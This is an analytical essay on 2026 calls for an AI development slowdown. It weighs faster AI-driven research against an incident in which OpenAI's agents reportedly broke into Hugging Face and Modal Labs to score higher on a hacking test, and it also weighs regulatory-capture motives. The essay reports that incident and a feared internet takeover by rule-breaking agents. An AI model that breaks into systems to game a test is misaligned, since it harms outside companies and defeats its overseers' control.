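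The companies may have measured different things. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict code, while Google DeepMind's index combines many results. Progress may also have actually been slower at Google DeepMind, or the speed-up may have started later there. On 29 November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

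METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The redactions are understandable, but readers cannot easily check whether the acceleration that Amodei describes is as large as he thinks.

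In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposed regular public reporting on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If several companies published these figures over several years, forecasters could at least make predictions about the speed-up in AI development and later check them.

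### Whether the pace surprised them

In his September essay, Amodei compares the new pace of AI progress with the old one, not with a forecast. He had written in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Fast progress in 2026 was within the range he expected, so it should have changed his views less than those of people who expected human-level AI decades later. The timing or size of the speed-up may still have surprised him, but he had not published a forecast precise enough to test this.

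Progress that someone expected can still give them a reason to act, because they may have planned to take a precaution once AI reached a certain ability. Carlsmith's criticism of predictable updates applies to risk estimates that rise after expected news, not to precautions planned this way. Amodei writes that it was wrong to think of building AI as rolling dice with a set chance of disaster, because people can change that chance by how they build and govern the technology.

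We would need to know what each employee had expected before 2026, and most signed without leaving a comment. They shared a concern that AI might speed up its own development in the future. Some may have expected this for years and signed when they finally had something to sign.

Support for the slowdown also did not depend on seeing work speed up at one's own company. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's September call within hours. A month later, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work. Hassabis may have been worried about progress elsewhere, or about what the escaped agents had done.

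### The escaped agents as a rival explanation

On 21 July, a week before the employees' letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking skills. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading supporter of faster AI development until then. He called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. Altman later said companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

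At OpenAI, the timing fits a response to the break-in better than a response to a failed forecast. Altman spoke after the break-in and mentioned it, while the company's statement on the letter still described pacing as a future need. OpenAI published its evidence of faster progress only in November, though its leaders would have known about it earlier.

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. *When AI builds itself* used internal data to argue that AI was already speeding up the company's research, and warned that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The break-in can't explain that warning, but it may explain why Amodei's request had become stronger by September, when he gave the break-in as one of his two reasons. By then, Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents involving its own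 models.

Amodei's argument depends on both the speed of progress and the agents' behaviour. The agents did little damage because their abilities were limited. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was just as willing to break rules could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Slow progress would give companies time to correct the behaviour, and faster progress would have been less frightening if the agents had behaved well.

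An invented example shows why nobody can neatly divide the credit between faster progress and the break-in. Suppose a disaster requires agents that are able to cause it and willing to try. Someone first estimates a 20% chance of ability within a year and a 10% chance of willingness, which gives a risk of 2%. Faster progress then raises the chance of ability to 50%, and the break-in raises the chance of willingness to 30%. Faster progress alone would raise the risk to 5%, and the break-in alone would raise it to 6%, but together they raise it to 15%. Nearly half of that 13-point increase occurs only because both chances rose.

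The break-in was also evidence of how fast AI was advancing, since weaker agents could not have carried it out. Researchers could better separate the two influences by asking employees what they had expected of AI's abilities and, separately, of its behaviour. Anthropic's delay of its next model offers a small clue. Lotz reports Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model and improve its alignment.

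### Share sales, elections and "regulatory capture"

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when people accused it of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

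Others made a related argument about money. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race, had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader benefits if its rivals cannot catch up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the June warning about self-improving AI came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Warnings that a product may soon transform the world can attract investors as well as regulators. The computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that AI companies were all joining a "hype train".

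These motives explain some of the responses better than others. They give Anthropic a reason to want a slowdown, but Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with it, also welcomed the September essay. A company that is behind might want the leader to slow down, so their support does not prove sincerity either. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, who sells the chips that faster development requires, disagreed. More than a thousand employees of rival companies shared fewer commercial interests, though many AI workers own shares in their employers.

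The details of the waiting period are some evidence against regulatory capture. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company catching up with older technology would not have to wait. The leading company would lose the most. Parekh also writes that the proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Small firms would be exempt, but a new company that reached the frontier would have to pay for evaluations and audits, which an established company can afford more easily.

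Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them should not shield a company from lawsuits. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. A company trying to capture its regulator would more naturally want one weak national standard and immunity for meeting it.

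Parekh reports that Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The company calls these steps experiments, so it can reverse them. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. Investors apparently did not expect the plan to badly damage the business, though other news may also have affected the price.

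The company's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. A sincere company might choose the shorter wait because waiting longer on its own would let less careful rivals overtake it, while a cynical one might choose it to look responsible with little sacrifice. Both would also ask for a rule that binds everyone, so we can't tell from the request alone whether the company is sincere.

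Politics may also have affected the timing. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, the September essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety. When the November proposals came out, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democratic leaders had joined calls for a law, while Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. A company that expected new rules would have good reason to propose its own first. This could explain Amodei's legislative outline in November, but not the employees' letter in July or his call in September, which both came before the election.

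Few people outside Anthropic seem to have accepted the outline so far, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception there as "chilly". Sacks and Lifland both criticised it within days. Sacks suspected Anthropic of writing rules for its own benefit, while Lifland thought the rules would not slow the company down enough.
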